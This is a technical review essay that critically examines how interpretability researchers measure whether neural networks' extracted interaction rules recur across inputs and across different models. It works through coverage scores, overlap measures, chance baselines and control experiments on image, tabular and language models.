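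If each face had 40 salient interactions, 83.0% would mean that about 33 of them were in the dictionary of 100, so the average dictionary entry would be salient in only a third of the faces. The rules do recur if the entries are a small share of the possible rules, but the network is far from applying a fixed set of 100 rules to every face. Nine parts also allow only 511 different sets, so a dictionary of 100 would cover a fair number of rules by chance.

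### Building and scoring on the same inputs

Both papers describe computing the frequencies and the coverage on the same inputs, which favours the dictionary. In the invented example, ρ(6) is 1 even though four of the six interactions occur on a single motorbike, and those four entries might be useless on a fourth motorbike.

The inflation is probably modest for 100 motorbikes, since each one adds at most one to any interaction's count and so can only affect whether rules near the cut-off enter the dictionary. It could matter more for 20 birds. Building the dictionary from half of the motorbikes and scoring it on the other half would fix the problem.

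Researchers who study circuits, the groups of internal parts that carry out a task, often find a circuit on one set of inputs and test it on another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of neurons using one prompt per question, then tested the same groups on other prompts.

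### Who decides that two variables are the same?

Tabular data is already aligned, because a column means the same thing in every row. For images and 3D shapes, people align the parts by labeling them. ShapeNet came with labels for a motorbike's wheels and frame, which Li and Zhang divided further into front wheel, back wheel, front frame, mid frame and back frame. If an annotator swapped the front and back wheel labels on half of the motorbikes, one recurring rule about the front wheel would appear as two rules, each half as frequent.

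Annotators also determine which rules can appear. The annotated parts of the faces and birds cover only the foreground, and Li and Zhang averaged each effect over versions of the background ranging from fully masked to fully visible. So if a network recognised birds partly by the branches behind them, its list of rules could not include one about branches.

Li and Zhang also tried extraction without annotated parts, using an algorithm to divide each face into patches of similar pixels. The lists were still short, and Li and Zhang showed patches that formed "half face" and "two eyes" combinations as examples of rules that transferred between faces. But without shared labels, someone has to judge whether two rules are the same. Li and Zhang also report no coverage figure for this experiment.

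Matching rules across inputs is even harder for text. Li and Zhang extracted rules from a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences. In "It's just not very smart", the third and fourth words, "not very", lowered the score for positive sentiment by 2.56. In "It is not too fast and not too slow", the third and fourth words, "not too", raised it by 6.49. Matching by position would treat these as one rule with opposite effects. The test would not pool these two sentences, because they belong to different categories, but the same clash could easily occur within a category. Matching by word would leave it unclear whether "not too", which occurs twice in the second sentence with effects of 6.49 and 4.87, is one rule or two.

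The problem is worse for language models because prompts vary so much. Lou and colleagues select ten words from each prompt as variables and treat the others as a fixed background, so the variables in one prompt may have no counterpart in another. Li and Zhang give examples of rules from text but do not report coverage for them. Zhang and colleagues report coverage only for ResNet-50 and PointNet, although most of the models in their paper are language models. The numerical evidence for transfer across inputs therefore comes only from tables, images and 3D shapes.

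Haklay and colleagues offer a partial solution, developed for circuits. They divide every prompt into labelled spans, which together form a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" gets the label "Subject", and so does "Black Plague" in another prompt, even though it is two words long. A person or a language model can write the schema. One could treat each span as an input variable and compute ρ(k) as usual.

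However, the choice of spans affects the results. For prompts like the one about the war, the human schema split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. A language model working from the prompts alone put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits found with its schema reproduced the network's behaviour less well. When Haklay and colleagues also told the language model which positions mattered most in the network, its schema separated the digits as the human one did. They acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas. Their method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out a lot of ordinary text.

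### Categories that contain the answer

The tic-tac-toe experiment has a different weakness. Each input is a finished board, and the network classifies whether X has won. Li and Zhang divided the winning boards into eight groups, one for each way to get three in a row, but computed coverage only for boards on which X holds the middle row (cells 4, 5 and 6).

Every board in this group therefore contains the same winning row, {4, 5, 6}, and both networks classified the games with 100% accuracy. A network that has learned the game has to respond to that row somehow, so we would expect it to recur in the extracted rules. The experiment is a useful check that extraction can find a known pattern, but it provides little evidence that networks develop shared rules in categories where nobody has built in the pattern.

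This concern also applies to the faces, though less strongly. Everyone in the sample wears glasses, and two of the nine variables are the left eye and the right eye, so any network that detects glasses reliably will probably have salient rules about those regions. Motorbikes are a better test because no single combination of parts defines the category. Their coverage in 2026 was also lower than that of the faces.

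### Rules that recur everywhere

Rules may recur across inputs and still have little to do with the category. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran almost the same test on the internal parts of language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples. They then calculated the share of each example's selected parts that belonged to the circuit, and averaged it over the examples. This is the formula for ρ(k), with a frequency cut-off instead of a fixed dictionary size.

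When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the median share was 88.6% across six tasks and five models. But disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own; the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. The same blocks recurred largely because the models used them whatever the task. When the parts were individual neurons, the median share was only 3.9%, but disabling a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task far more than disabling another task's.

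The coverage results for interactions don't include this comparison. The obvious control is to score the dictionary from one category on inputs from another. If the dictionary built from faces with glasses covered faces without glasses equally well, its rules would concern faces in general, or perhaps just how the annotators divided them. All 50 faces in the 2026 experiment have glasses, so this test would require new annotations. The control is barely possible for motorbikes, because their rules involve parts such as the front wheel and gas tank, which a chair doesn't have.

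Yavuz shows how a generic effect can be mistaken for a specific one. When Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities, setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing the same neurons reduced it by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This is successful transfer by the usual standards, but replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The values were nearly constant across questions, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

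Masking could create the same illusion. A rule about the nose might recur because blanking out the middle of any face disrupts the network. Replacing the nose with one from another photograph, as Yavuz did with neuron values, would help show whether the network is responding to the nose or to the blank.

### What a low score can mean

Low coverage is just as hard to interpret. The simplest explanation is that the network has not learned any common rules, and Li and Zhang found lower coverage in networks they had trained on mislabelled or noisy data. But the extraction method can also lower coverage. With a threshold of 0.10, a rule with an effect of 0.11 on one motorbike and 0.09 on the next counts as a failure to recur, although the network treats the two almost identically.

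Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this instability can look like a real difference. They gave language models a simple copying task, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed between common and rare words, but they also differed when the team repeated the extraction with words of similar frequency. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, the team applied it to small networks they had trained to use two separate mechanisms, and it found one.

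For interactions, this suggests weighting each rule by its absolute effect as well as counting the rules in common. If many weak rules are missing from the dictionary, coverage by count will be low even though the shared rules account for most of the output.

Sometimes the rules are too complicated to recur. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, another paper from Zhang's group, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied KataGo, a program that beats top human players. They extracted the network's interactions between ten stones on a board, most of which had a high order. They show three rules of order three that transferred to a second board and one of order eight that did not. An eight-stone pattern can recur only on a board that contains all eight stones, so the failure may reflect Go positions more than the network.

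Zhou and colleagues traced the high-order rules partly to masking. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones at random often leaves one side far ahead, where KataGo's score levels off. They corrected the score for this imbalance and added an optional penalty on rules of order six or more, which gave simpler rules. The correction removes a plausible artefact, but the penalty is more questionable because it favours the kind of rule that transfers most easily, whether or not the network relies on it.

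A network may also use several strategies within one category. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Without the tag, the classifier would have to rely on something else, such as the animal's shape. Suppose half the photographs share 30 rules about the tag and the other half share 30 different rules about shape. A dictionary of 30 rules would cover, on average, half of a photograph's rules, while a dictionary of 60 would cover them all. The low score at 30 would wrongly suggest noise, and the perfect score at 60 would hide the two strategies.

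Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this kind of merging in circuits. They mixed addition problems with a task of remembering which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A single circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A reader could not tell from those scores that it combined two mechanisms.

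They also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as asking about the first box or the eighth. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median overlap between the circuits' connections was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction, and 0.45 for neither. Counting what two circuits share can therefore be a poor way to tell whether they are interchangeable.

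Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the examples before extracting anything. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a similar idea for images, which is to map the important pixels in each image and then cluster the maps to find typical and unusual strategies. One could cluster lists of interactions in the same way and build a dictionary for each cluster. The clusters would need testing on new inputs, since an algorithm can find groups even in noise. Delzer and Bender also report that the image method performs poorly on complex features and very small groups. Misaligned variables could produce false clusters too, with one group for each way of labelling the wheels. If-then rules avoid part of this difficulty, because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies.

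## Testing across models: do other networks use the same rules?

Coverage is measured on a single network. That network's rules may recur across a hundred motorbike samples and still be specific to it, because of its design or the random numbers its training started from. The model-to-model test therefore keeps the input fixed and looks for the same rules in another network trained for the same task.

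### Running the comparison

The test has five steps:

1. Choose two networks trained for the same task. They can share an architecture (the arrangement of their layers) and differ only in their random starting values, or they can have different architectures.
2. Give both networks the same input, divided into the same variables.
3. Choose one output score to explain in both networks.
4. Extract the salient interactions from each network.
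5. Compute the overlap between the two lists.

Both networks can usually receive identical masked images or 3D shapes. Language models are harder to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of "Elements", which GPT-2 splits into "Element" and "s" but LLaMA-7B treats as one token. Researchers therefore use whole words as variables and mask all the tokens of a word together.

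The baselines still differ between models. Each language model represents a token as a list of numbers whose meaning is specific to that model, so each needs its own list to stand for "no information". A poor baseline can split one rule into many, so two models may appear to use different rules only because one has a worse baseline.

Let Ω¹ and Ω² be the sets of salient interactions from the first and second network. The overlap is

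γ = |Ω¹ ∩ Ω²| / |Ω¹|

Suppose the first network has 20 salient interactions, the second has 50, and they share 15. Then γ is 15/20, or 0.75, as a fraction of the first network's interactions, and 15/50, or 0.30, as a fraction of the second's. The second network has most of the first one's rules, along with 35 others.

Raising the second network's threshold can only remove rules from Ω², so γ falls or stays the same. If that threshold were zero, almost every set of variables would count as salient and γ would be close to 1. Raising the first network's threshold removes its weakest rules from the comparison. This usually increases γ, because a rule that is strong in one network is more likely to be at least weakly present in the other.

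Chen and colleagues avoid some of this by taking the same number of top-ranked interactions from each network, which makes the overlap between two networks the same in both directions. But they then have to take as many rules from a network with 20 strong ones as from a network with 80, so the smaller network's list includes many weak rules. They also extend the measure to any number of networks by counting only the interactions that all of them share. Adding networks can lower that figure but never raise it, so an overlap among five networks is not comparable with an overlap between two.

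### Handwritten digits

Li and Zhang reported the first results in 2023. Their most detailed figures are for two image classifier designs, VGG-13 and VGG-16, trained to distinguish handwritten threes from other digits. They compared two VGG-13 networks with each other, then two VGG-16 networks. In each pair, they fixed the second network's threshold at 5% of its strongest effect and raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30%. They then repeated the comparison with adversarially trained networks, whose training includes images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

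| First network's threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, normal training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, normal training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With both thresholds at 5%, about 40% of a normally trained network's rules were missing from its twin. This is a large gap, given that the twins had the same architecture and task, and Li and Zhang report 100% accuracy for both designs. But accuracy depends only on real images, while the rules come almost entirely from masked ones, so two networks can classify every real three correctly and still give quite different scores to a three with half its parts missing.

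The values near 0.95 are more impressive, but they come from a lenient comparison. A rule counts as shared if its effect is 30% of the maximum in the first network and only 6% in the second, even if it raises the score in one and lowers it in the other, because this version of γ ignores signs. The high values show that the strongest rules of one network nearly always have some noticeable effect in the other. This is a weaker claim than that the networks use 95% of the same rules.

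Li and Zhang also tested pairs with different architectures, such as a VGG network and a ResNet. Across all their comparisons, γ rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95 as the first network's threshold increased. The overlap therefore also occurs between networks with different architectures.

Adversarial training increased γ in nine of the twelve comparisons in the table, left it unchanged in two and lowered it by 0.01 in one. The largest increase was 0.06. This is weak evidence that adversarial training makes rules more transferable, because each row describes a single pair of networks, and another pair trained from new random starts might differ by as much.

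Training a network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs could discourage high-order rules, which other networks are less likely to share. In a separate experiment on a VGG-16 network, Li and Zhang altered images adversarially and measured how sensitive the interactions were to the change. The sensitivity score rose from 0.81 for interactions of order one to 14.89 for order six. Li and Zhang did not check whether the adversarially trained networks had fewer high-order rules.

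### Language models

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues applied the test to 16 open language models. Six belong to the Qwen family and three to the LLaMA family. The others are BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, Falcon-7B, GLM-Z1-9B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. Each prompt was the beginning of a sentence, and the models had to predict the next token. Twenty prompts came from financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lou and colleagues chose ten meaningful words in each prompt as variables. They compared only selected pairs of models because testing all 120 would have taken too much computing.

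They also tightened the definition of a shared interaction. It must be salient and have the same sign in both models, and an AND rule can't match an OR rule over the same words. In one of their examples, the rule "'fly' OR 'airspace' is present" lowers the score for the next word "rules" by 0.53. Another model shares this rule only if it has the same OR rule with a salient negative effect, though the size of the effect can differ.

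Under this definition, the models shared few rules. The number of shared interactions ranged from 2 to 22, compared with 58 to 78 non-shared ones. Even if the highest shared count occurred alongside the lowest non-shared count, γ would be only 22/80, or 27.5%. At the other extreme, it would be 2/80, or 2.5%. (Both pairs of extremes add up to 80, which suggests that each model's list had about 80 interactions.)

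Lou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that advanced language models may be converging on common patterns. They base this mainly on another measure, the shared-effect ratio κ. For each prompt, they add up the effects of one model's shared interactions to get v_shared, and those of its non-shared interactions to get v_non. Then

κ = average over prompts of |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|)

They compute κ from each model's side and report the mean, which hides any asymmetry. A reported κ of 0.65 could come from 0.65 on both sides or from 0.9 on one side and 0.4 on the other.

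Among the stronger models, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46% on the financial prompts. A caption in the paper gives this as more than two-thirds of the prediction score, but the lower end of the range is below that. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B had lower values. The pattern was similar on WikiText, where the small Qwen2.5-1.5B also tended to score low.

The difference may have little to do with how advanced the models are. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, whereas the other models learned to predict the next token, which is the task in this experiment. The low values of the first two may reflect that mismatch. Falcon-7B is a fairer comparison, but it is only one model.

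The stronger models are also not fully independent of one another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, for example, is a LLaMA model with further training. Lou and colleagues point out that κ was also high between different families, so shared ancestry does not fully explain it. But developers train recent models on much of the same public text, and two models can learn the same phrase for that reason alone. The "advanced" models were all open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger or closed frontier models.

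The sample is also small. Lou and colleagues report that shared interactions dominate on some prompts and non-shared ones on others. If κ had a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the average over 20 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.07, and differences of a few percentage points between pairs would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

Several studies have found that networks are more likely to share simple rules than complex ones. Chen and colleagues found this for pairs of sentiment classifiers, language models and image classifiers. Lou and colleagues found that shared interactions were concentrated at low orders. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same for two pairs of language models. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They report the proportion of interactions shared at each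 order, which was highest at orders one and two. They draw no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where there were very few interactions.

Networks agree more often on simple rules, which Zhang's group takes as a sign that these rules are more reliable. The group also treats sharing as evidence that a rule will generalise to new data. But noise in the scores would produce the same pattern, because it distorts high-order effects most. Even if two networks relied equally on a simple rule and a complicated one, their scores would agree less often on the complicated one.

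### Three measures of agreement

The models that Lou and colleagues tested share at most 27.5% of their rules by count. The stronger models overlap by 61% to 77% on κ, which is not a simple count of shared rules. An invented example shows how both figures can be true.

Suppose a model has 80 salient interactions for a prompt, and another model shares ten of them. The ten shared interactions all raise the score, by a total of 6. Of the 70 non-shared interactions, some raise the score by a total of 21 and the rest lower it by a total of 19, so their absolute effects total 40 but their net effect is +2.

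| Measure | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 10 / (10 + 70) | 12.5% |
| Absolute strength | 6 / (6 + 40) | 13% |
| Net effect (κ) | 6 / (6 + 2) | 75% |

The rules are the same in every row, but a researcher would conclude that the models mostly use different rules if they reported the count, and that the models mostly agree if they reported κ.

The gap arises because positive and negative effects cancel in κ. If the non-shared interactions instead raised the score by 30 and lowered it by 10, their count and their total absolute effect of 40 would not change, but their net effect would be 20 and κ would drop to 6/26, or 23%. Replacing the ten shared rules in the original example with a single rule worth +6 would leave κ at 75%.

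The relation can be written exactly. Let A_s be the total absolute effect of the shared interactions and u_s the fraction of it that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. Let A_n and u_n be the same quantities for the non-shared interactions. For one prompt,

κ = u_s·A_s / (u_s·A_s + u_n·A_n)

If u_s and u_n are equal, they drop out and κ equals agreement by absolute strength. If the non-shared interactions cancel more than the shared ones, κ is higher. In the example, u_s is 1 and u_n is 2/40, or 0.05, so the non-shared interactions get a twentieth of the weight of the shared ones.

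This matters for the results on language models, because Lou and colleagues found that non-shared interactions cancelled much more than shared ones and were weaker on average. Agreement by absolute strength should therefore be higher than agreement by count and lower than κ, at least on a typical prompt. It would be the most useful figure to have for each pair, since it gives little weight to trivial rules but still counts large effects that cancel out.

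*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* also writes the measure as γ, but it does use absolute strength, with the same-sign rule. It tracks the interactions in language models during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and compares each model with one of a different architecture. In most cases, interactions shared with the comparison model made up more than 50% of the total strength of those preserved through fine-tuning. For the interactions that fine-tuning removed, the figure was about zero. The paper describes the first result as more than half of the preserved interactions being shared, but the formula doesn't establish that, because a few strong interactions could account for most of the total strength.

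Lou and colleagues defend κ by arguing that interactions which cancel behave like noise. Some probably are noise, but cancellation is poor evidence of it. In the "not very good" example, the rules represent negation with an effect for "good" and an effect for "not" combined with "good" that nearly cancels it. For the whole phrase, only 20% of the total absolute effect (1.5 out of 7.5) remains after cancellation. A network that handles "not" sensibly would therefore look noisy by this standard.

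Cancellation also depends on which words are present. Suppose one non-shared rule adds 5 when "profit" and "rose" are both present, and another subtracts 5 when "profit" and "tax" are both present. They cancel on the full prompt, so they contribute nothing to v_non. If "tax" is masked, only the first rule applies and the score rises by 5. Both rules affect the network's behaviour, but κ doesn't capture this because it is computed only on the full prompt.

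κ considers only one of the 1,024 masked inputs that universal matching covers, so it is an odd way to compare two explanations. Averaging κ over all the masked inputs would show how much of the agreement depends on cancellation in the full prompt. For now, a high κ supports only the conclusion that, on the full prompt, the rules two models share have a larger net effect on the score than the remaining rules.

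### Choosing a word that both models rate highly

Two language models often predict different next words. If one predicts "rose" and the other "fell", it makes little sense to compare the first model's rules for "rose" with the second's rules for "fell", so the researcher has to choose one target word and explain its score in both models.

Lou and colleagues rank every candidate token in each model, add the two ranks, and choose the token with the lowest sum. Here is an invented example:

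| Candidate | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| fell | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| slipped | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The target is "fell", so the comparison covers why both models give "fell" a high probability but not why model A ranks "rose" higher, which is where the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues are stricter and use a token that both models rank first. This example has no such token, so their comparison would exclude the prompt.

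Either way, the results describe only how similar two models' rules are when both models favour the same word. They don't show how similar the models are in general, or whether they agree on 90% of prompts or 10%.

The choice of target word may also affect the signs of the rules. A word that both models rate highly usually has a much higher score with the full prompt than with every variable masked. The effects in each model must add up to that increase, so both lists tend to lean towards positive effects, which makes two interactions more likely to have the same sign. Lou and colleagues report that most shared interactions are positive, and treat this as evidence that shared rules are reliable. Some of this pattern may come from choosing words that both models already favour.

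The choice of target word could contribute to the difference in κ between stronger and weaker models. Two strong models often have the same first choice, so the target is the word each would produce. For a strong and a weak model, the target may be a compromise that neither ranks first. If models have less consistent rules for words they do not favour, κ will be lower for the strong and weak pair, even if the rules for preferred words are equally similar in both pairs. Lou and colleagues could check this by comparing only pairs and prompts with similar summed ranks.

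The same issue is milder for image classifiers. Li and Zhang always explained the score for the correct label, regardless of what the network predicted. But their networks were between 95.67% and 100% accurate, so both networks in a pair nearly always predicted that label anyway.

For language models, one could explain the word that actually comes next in the source text, or explain both "rose" and "fell" in both models. If the same rules appeared in both models for each word and differed only in strength, the models would be weighting the same evidence differently. If different rules appeared, they would be relying on different evidence. The current results cannot distinguish these cases because they include no explanations for the points in the prompts where the models disagree.

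### Teachers and students

Wang and colleagues avoid this selection effect. They study distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model, and they explain the score of a reference answer from the dataset. The score is based on the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the answer's tokens, so it covers the whole answer instead of one word. The work comes from Tongji University, outside Zhang's group, although one author, Wen Shen, has also published with Zhang.

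They rank all the AND interactions in each model by absolute effect, take the top 10%, and compute the share that appears in both lists. They tested six methods of distillation:

| Student | Teacher | Overlap before distillation | Overlap after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-0.1B | GPT-2-1.5B | 19.81% | 23.05% to 26.96% |
| OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | 21.96% | 21.47% to 26.54% |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 21.35% | 21.55% to 31.60% |

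The overlap rose in 17 of the 18 cases. A meaningful measure should rise here, because imitating the teacher ought to make the student's rules more similar to the teacher's. The rise also fits the Model Assumption better than a fixed level of agreement would. But most of the increases are small. Even in the best case, more than two-thirds of the student's top interactions were missing from the teacher's list, although the two models belonged to the same family and the student had learned from the teacher.

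The extraction method probably explains part of this. Wang and colleagues apply the AND formula directly, without OR rules or a tolerance for noise. An OR relationship between several words therefore becomes many AND interactions, and small differences between models can change which of those rank in the top 10%.

The lists are also long. Ten words have 1,023 possible AND interactions, so the top 10% contains 102, more than the average number of salient interactions Zhang and colleagues found in any of their models. The weakest entries may be on a list because of noise, in which case they would seldom appear on both. As in the other studies, the overlap was higher for simple interactions than for complex ones.

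The way Zhang's group extracts rules can instead raise the measured overlap. Chen and colleagues developed a method that extracts rules from several networks jointly and is designed to favour rules the networks share. The same two networks could therefore have a γ of 0.3 when their rules are extracted separately and 0.6 when they are extracted jointly.

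## How much agreement would chance produce? Baselines and control experiments

Whether an overlap of 0.3 is impressive depends on how much two unrelated lists of rules would share. Researchers can estimate this by calculating the expected overlap between random lists, or by running the same test on networks that have no common rules to find, such as untrained ones.

### Chance coverage

If an input's salient interactions were drawn at random from M possible ones, each would have probability k/M of being in a dictionary of k interactions fixed beforehand. The expected coverage would therefore be k/M, however many salient interactions the input has.

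Zhang and colleagues used nine variables for both faces and motorbikes. Nine variables form 512 sets, including the empty set, and each set can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so M is 1,024. An arbitrary dictionary of 100 interactions would therefore cover 9.8% of the salient ones. The published figures are far higher, at 83.0% for faces and 68.7% for motorbikes.

But many of the 1,024 interactions are unlikely to be salient, because trained networks tend to encode rules with few variables. Nine variables form 9 singles, 36 pairs and 84 triples, or 129 sets. If every salient interaction had order one to three, M would be 258 and chance coverage 39%. If the extraction also produced only AND rules, M would be 129 and chance coverage 78%.

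The researchers fill the dictionary with the interactions that are salient most often in the same inputs they then score, so chance produces higher coverage than it would with an arbitrary dictionary. Suppose each of 50 faces has 40 salient interactions, chosen at random from 1,024. The average interaction is salient in about two faces, but by luck some are salient in five or more, and those enter the dictionary. If we model the number of faces per interaction with a binomial distribution, the 100 most frequent interactions account for about 463 of the 2,000 salient ones, a coverage of 23% by chance alone.

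| Possible interactions (nine variables) | M | Chance coverage, dictionary fixed beforehand | Chance coverage, dictionary built from the same 50 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AND and OR | 1,024 | 9.8% | 23% |
| AND and OR, orders one to three | 258 | 39% | 52% |
| AND only, orders one to three | 129 | 78% | 84% |

These percentages don't appear in any of the papers. They come from counting, assuming 40 salient interactions per face, and are not estimates of the actual distribution of salient interactions. The last row doesn't apply to the 2026 results, which include OR rules.

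For 100 motorbikes, the first two rows of the last column would be 19% and 48%, because luck matters less with more inputs. Both published results therefore beat chance even when the candidates are limited to orders one to three, but the margin for motorbikes shrinks from 59 percentage points over the most lenient baseline to 21 over the stricter one.

The number of variables matters just as much. Li and Zhang give the same range of dictionary sizes, 30 to 100 interactions, for all their datasets. Their wi-fi data come from *Wireless Indoor Localization* (2017), which records the strength of seven wi-fi signals on a smartphone in one of four rooms. Seven variables allow only 128 AND interactions, so a dictionary of 100 covers 78% of them by chance if order is unrestricted. The figure is 39% for the birds, which have eight variables, and 20% for the motorbikes, which have nine. For the wi-fi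 data, a coverage of 80% would be far above the 23% expected by chance with a dictionary of 30 interactions, but barely above chance with 100.

### Chance overlap

The calculation for two networks is similar. If the second network's |Ω²| salient interactions are chosen at random from M candidates, each of the first network's interactions has a probability of |Ω²|/M of being among them. For 40 salient interactions, chance overlap is 8% if the candidates are all 512 AND interactions, and 31% if they are only the 129 of order one to three.

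Li and Zhang published a baseline for this test. For each pair of networks, they drew two random sets of interactions from all 2^n possible ones, matching the sizes of the real lists, and computed the overlap. It was usually below 0.05, compared with 0.5 to 0.95 for the real lists, so the real lists don't overlap merely because they are long.

However, the baseline is low because it draws from every order equally. Most of the 512 sets of nine variables have order four, five or six, where trained networks have relatively few strong rules. A fairer baseline draws random sets with the same number of interactions of each order as the real lists. Here is an invented example in which two networks have 40 salient AND interactions each, with the same distribution over orders:

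| Order | Possible sets | Salient in each network | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 84 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 126 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 255 | 40 | 17.9 |

The expected overlap is 17.9/40, or 45%, even though the pairs, triples and quadruples are random. Half of this overlap comes from the nine single-variable rules, which all match automatically if each of the nine parts matters to both networks.

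Whether to use the order-matched baseline depends on the question. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* (2024) reported that interactions of medium order dominate untrained networks, and *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* derived a formula for the pattern. In an untrained network, the total strength of the interactions of order m is proportional to the number of sets of that order, so the average strength per set is the same at every order. Drawing from all orders equally is therefore a reasonable model of a network that has learned nothing. If real networks beat that baseline, they have more in common than two untrained networks would, and if they also beat the order-matched baseline, they share more than a preference for simple rules.

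A still stricter baseline would also match how often each variable appears. If two glasses detectors both responded strongly to the eyes, many of their pairs and triples would include an eye. This alone would raise the overlap, even if the networks combined the eyes with other parts of the face in unrelated ways. Yavuz used this kind of matching in work on individual neurons, comparing the selected neurons with twelve random ones spread over the layers in the same proportions. One experiment also compared them with neurons that were highly active but had a low estimated effect.

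The same arithmetic applies to the results on language models. In the comparison of 16 models, each list had about 80 of 2,048 interactions. Two random lists of that size would share 3.1 interactions on average, and about 1.6 with the same sign if signs were random too. The models shared between 2 and 22, so the lowest result is close to even the lenient baseline and the highest is far above it. Limiting the candidates to orders one to three would raise the number expected by chance to about nine.

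In the distillation study, each network's list contained the top 10% of all AND interactions, so two random lists would overlap by about 10%. Before distillation, the student and teacher lists already overlapped by 20% to 22%, about twice the chance level. After distillation, they overlapped by 21% to 32%.

### Random signs

Random signs also push β, the measure of consistent direction, above its minimum of 0.5. If an interaction is salient in four inputs, there are 16 equally likely patterns of random signs:

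| Split of signs | Number of patterns | β |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3–1 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 2–2 | 6 | 0.50 |

The average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5)/16, or 0.69. For an interaction salient in 50 inputs, the average falls to about 0.56, so Li and Zhang's typical value of more than 0.8 is well above chance for frequent interactions.

That comparison assumes that positive and negative effects are equally common. If 80% of all salient effects in a category were positive, a frequent interaction would have a β of about 0.8 even if nothing about that interaction determined its sign. Effects may well be mostly positive, as they tend to be for words that a language model favours. A better baseline would shuffle the signs among each input's salient interactions, which preserves the overall balance of positive and negative effects, and then recompute β.

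### Noisy labels and noisy inputs

Random sets show what the formulas produce without a network. Li and Zhang also tried to create networks with little to transfer. They think a network trained on wrong labels has to memorise the mislabelled examples one by one, so it should develop fewer common rules.

To test this on the wi-fi data, they gave random labels to a chosen share of the training examples, trained a small five-layer network on the altered data, and repeated this for several shares. Dictionaries of a given size usually covered much less when there was a lot of label noise, and the average β also fell.

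In a companion experiment, they left the labels unchanged and corrupted the inputs. After scaling each signal to a variance of one, they replaced each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random Gaussian noise and δ sets the noise level, from 0 (clean data) to 1 (only noise). Coverage was usually low for networks trained on noisy inputs, and β fell as δ increased.

These are the most informative controls published on interactions. They changed the training data but kept the architecture, variables and extraction method the same. Coverage therefore depends on both the method and what the network learned. A procedure that returned the same rules for every network would have failed this test.

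Both experiments are limited, however, because they used the dataset with only seven variables, where chance coverage is k/128 for a dictionary of size k. A network with random rules would reach 50% coverage with a dictionary of 64, so the test has little room to distinguish good networks from bad ones unless the dictionary is small.

Coverage can also fall because the lists of interactions get longer. A dictionary of 30 interactions can cover all of a list of 20 but at most half of a list of 60. If noisy training makes the lists longer, coverage with a small dictionary can drop even if the old rules still recur just as often. Reporting list length alongside coverage would separate this effect from a drop in how often the rules recur.

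Neither experiment measured the overlap between two networks. A useful follow-up would be to train one pair of networks on the same wrong labels and another pair on wrong labels that differ between the two networks. If only the first pair agreed, the shared rules would come from particular errors in the data. The networks could really have learned those rules even though the rules have nothing to do with the task.

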